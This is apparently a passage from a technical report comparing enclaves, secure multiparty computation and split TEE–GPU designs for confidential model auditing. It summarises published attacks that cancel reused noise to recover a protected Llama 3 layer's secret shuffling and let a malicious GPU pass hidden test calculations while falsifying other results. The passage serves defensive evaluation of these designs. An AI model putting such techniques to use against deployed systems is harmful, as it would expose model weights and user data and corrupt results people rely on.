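An enclave can prepare the random material that fast MPC systems need, so no separate organisation has to hold the masks. Putting a protected module in each server also removes most of the traffic, because the modules generate the material where the servers use it.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two versions of such a module. The earlier, semi-honest version cut one run of BERT-Base from 18.8 to 1.42 seconds and the preprocessing data from 17.1 to 0.1 GB. The paper's version, which also withstands a cheating host, takes 3.83 seconds, compared with 43.9 seconds for a similar protocol with an outside dealer. The last two figures come from a performance model of the design.

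But unlike an outside dealer, the module sees the masked inputs as well as the masks, so a broken module exposes the data much as a broken ordinary enclave would. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their design moves trust to the modules rather than removing it. They also find that computing each step directly inside the module would be slightly faster, at 3.82 seconds.

MPC still protects against a broken chip only if the dealer runs on a separate machine that never receives the masked values. The servers then have to download all the random material again, which in Case A could add about $34,000 in data charges. This combination therefore can't give owners both the speed and the independence from the chip. Li, Totonchi Asl and colleagues (2026) use trusted hardware for a related purpose, to reduce the messages that small devices exchange during comparisons.

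### An enclave for the model and MPC for the personal data

Suppose Case B also requires running the lender's language model on 2,000 test applications, and each answer is a single word. At the speeds in the TRUCE test, this takes under 2 minutes in an enclave and 6.8 hours with MPC. The ethnicity records don't need to go anywhere near the model:

1. The enclave runs the model and splits each decision into two shares.
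2. It encrypts one share for the lender's server and one for the agency's, and signs both.
3. The agency splits its ethnicity records in the same way.
4. The two servers match the people, count approvals in each group and release the gap.

This takes about the same resources as an enclave run plus the original Case B, and the agency no longer has to trust a chip with its records. Someone who breaks the enclave may learn the weights and the applications, but not anyone's ethnicity from the agency's file. They could also falsify the decisions, so a correct result still depends on the enclave.

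Gascón and Raykova put the cryptography inside the enclave instead. In their system for collecting statistics from Android phones, each phone sends one encrypted message. The enclave adds up the messages without decrypting them, and small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt only the total, with noise added. The enclave proves which program is running, but the system doesn't depend on the chip to keep the data secret, because even someone who broke into the enclave would see no individual's data.

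The earlier cryptographic version required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages. The new one needs only a single message from each phone, but it still only computes sums. For Case B, applicants could submit the decision they received and their ethnicity from their own phones, which would make matching unnecessary. The auditor would have to correct for the people who chose not to take part.

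### Splitting a model between an enclave and an ordinary GPU

An owner without a confidential GPU can keep the secrets in a processor enclave and send the heavy multiplications to an ordinary GPU. The enclave adds random noise to the input so that the owner doesn't have to trust the GPU with it. If the weight is 3, the input 4 and the noise 10, the GPU receives 14 and returns 42. The enclave then subtracts the effect of the noise, 3 × 10 = 30, to get the correct product, 12.

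The subtraction is difficult because, for a large table of weights, calculating the effect of new noise takes as much work as the multiplication the enclave was meant to avoid. Some systems therefore prepare a few noise patterns in advance and mix them in random proportions.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that this shortcut is unsafe. Suppose a system hides two inputs by adding the pattern (1, 2), multiplied by a new random number each time. The inputs 4 and 9 might become 11 and 23 in one run and 34 and 69 in another. In both runs, the second number minus twice the first is 1, as it is for the real inputs, because the noise cancels out. Real systems hide thousands of numbers behind perhaps ten patterns, so an attacker can cancel the noise and keep nearly all the information.

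The attacker learns the patterns by feeding in zeros, which come back as pure noise. Saini and colleagues used this to recover, in about six minutes, the secret shuffling that protected a layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, and showed that the attack scales to 405 billion weights. A second attack let a malicious GPU detect the enclave's hidden test calculations, return correct results for those and falsify the rest. Both attacks work even if the enclave itself has no flaws.

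Using fresh noise for every calculation prevents the attacks, but Saini and colleagues found it 37 to 55 times slower than reusing noise. With eight requests at a time, speed fell from 18.6 to 0.5 tokens per second. At those rates, the million tokens of long answers in Case A would take 15 hours with reused noise and 23 days with fresh noise. The test software used a single processor thread, so a tuned system should be faster. Preparing fresh noise before the audit would shorten the run but not reduce the total work.

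SpliTEE, by Batan Arachchige and colleagues, has a more modest goal, which is to hide the user's prompt but not the weights. An attacker who watched the GPU could reconstruct prompts with almost 80% accuracy when no noise was added, but with noise the reconstruction revealed no more than an unrelated prompt would. An owner considering any split design should ask whether the enclave draws new noise each time and whether it checks the GPU's results. If a confidential GPU is available and both sides trust its maker, they have little reason to split the model.
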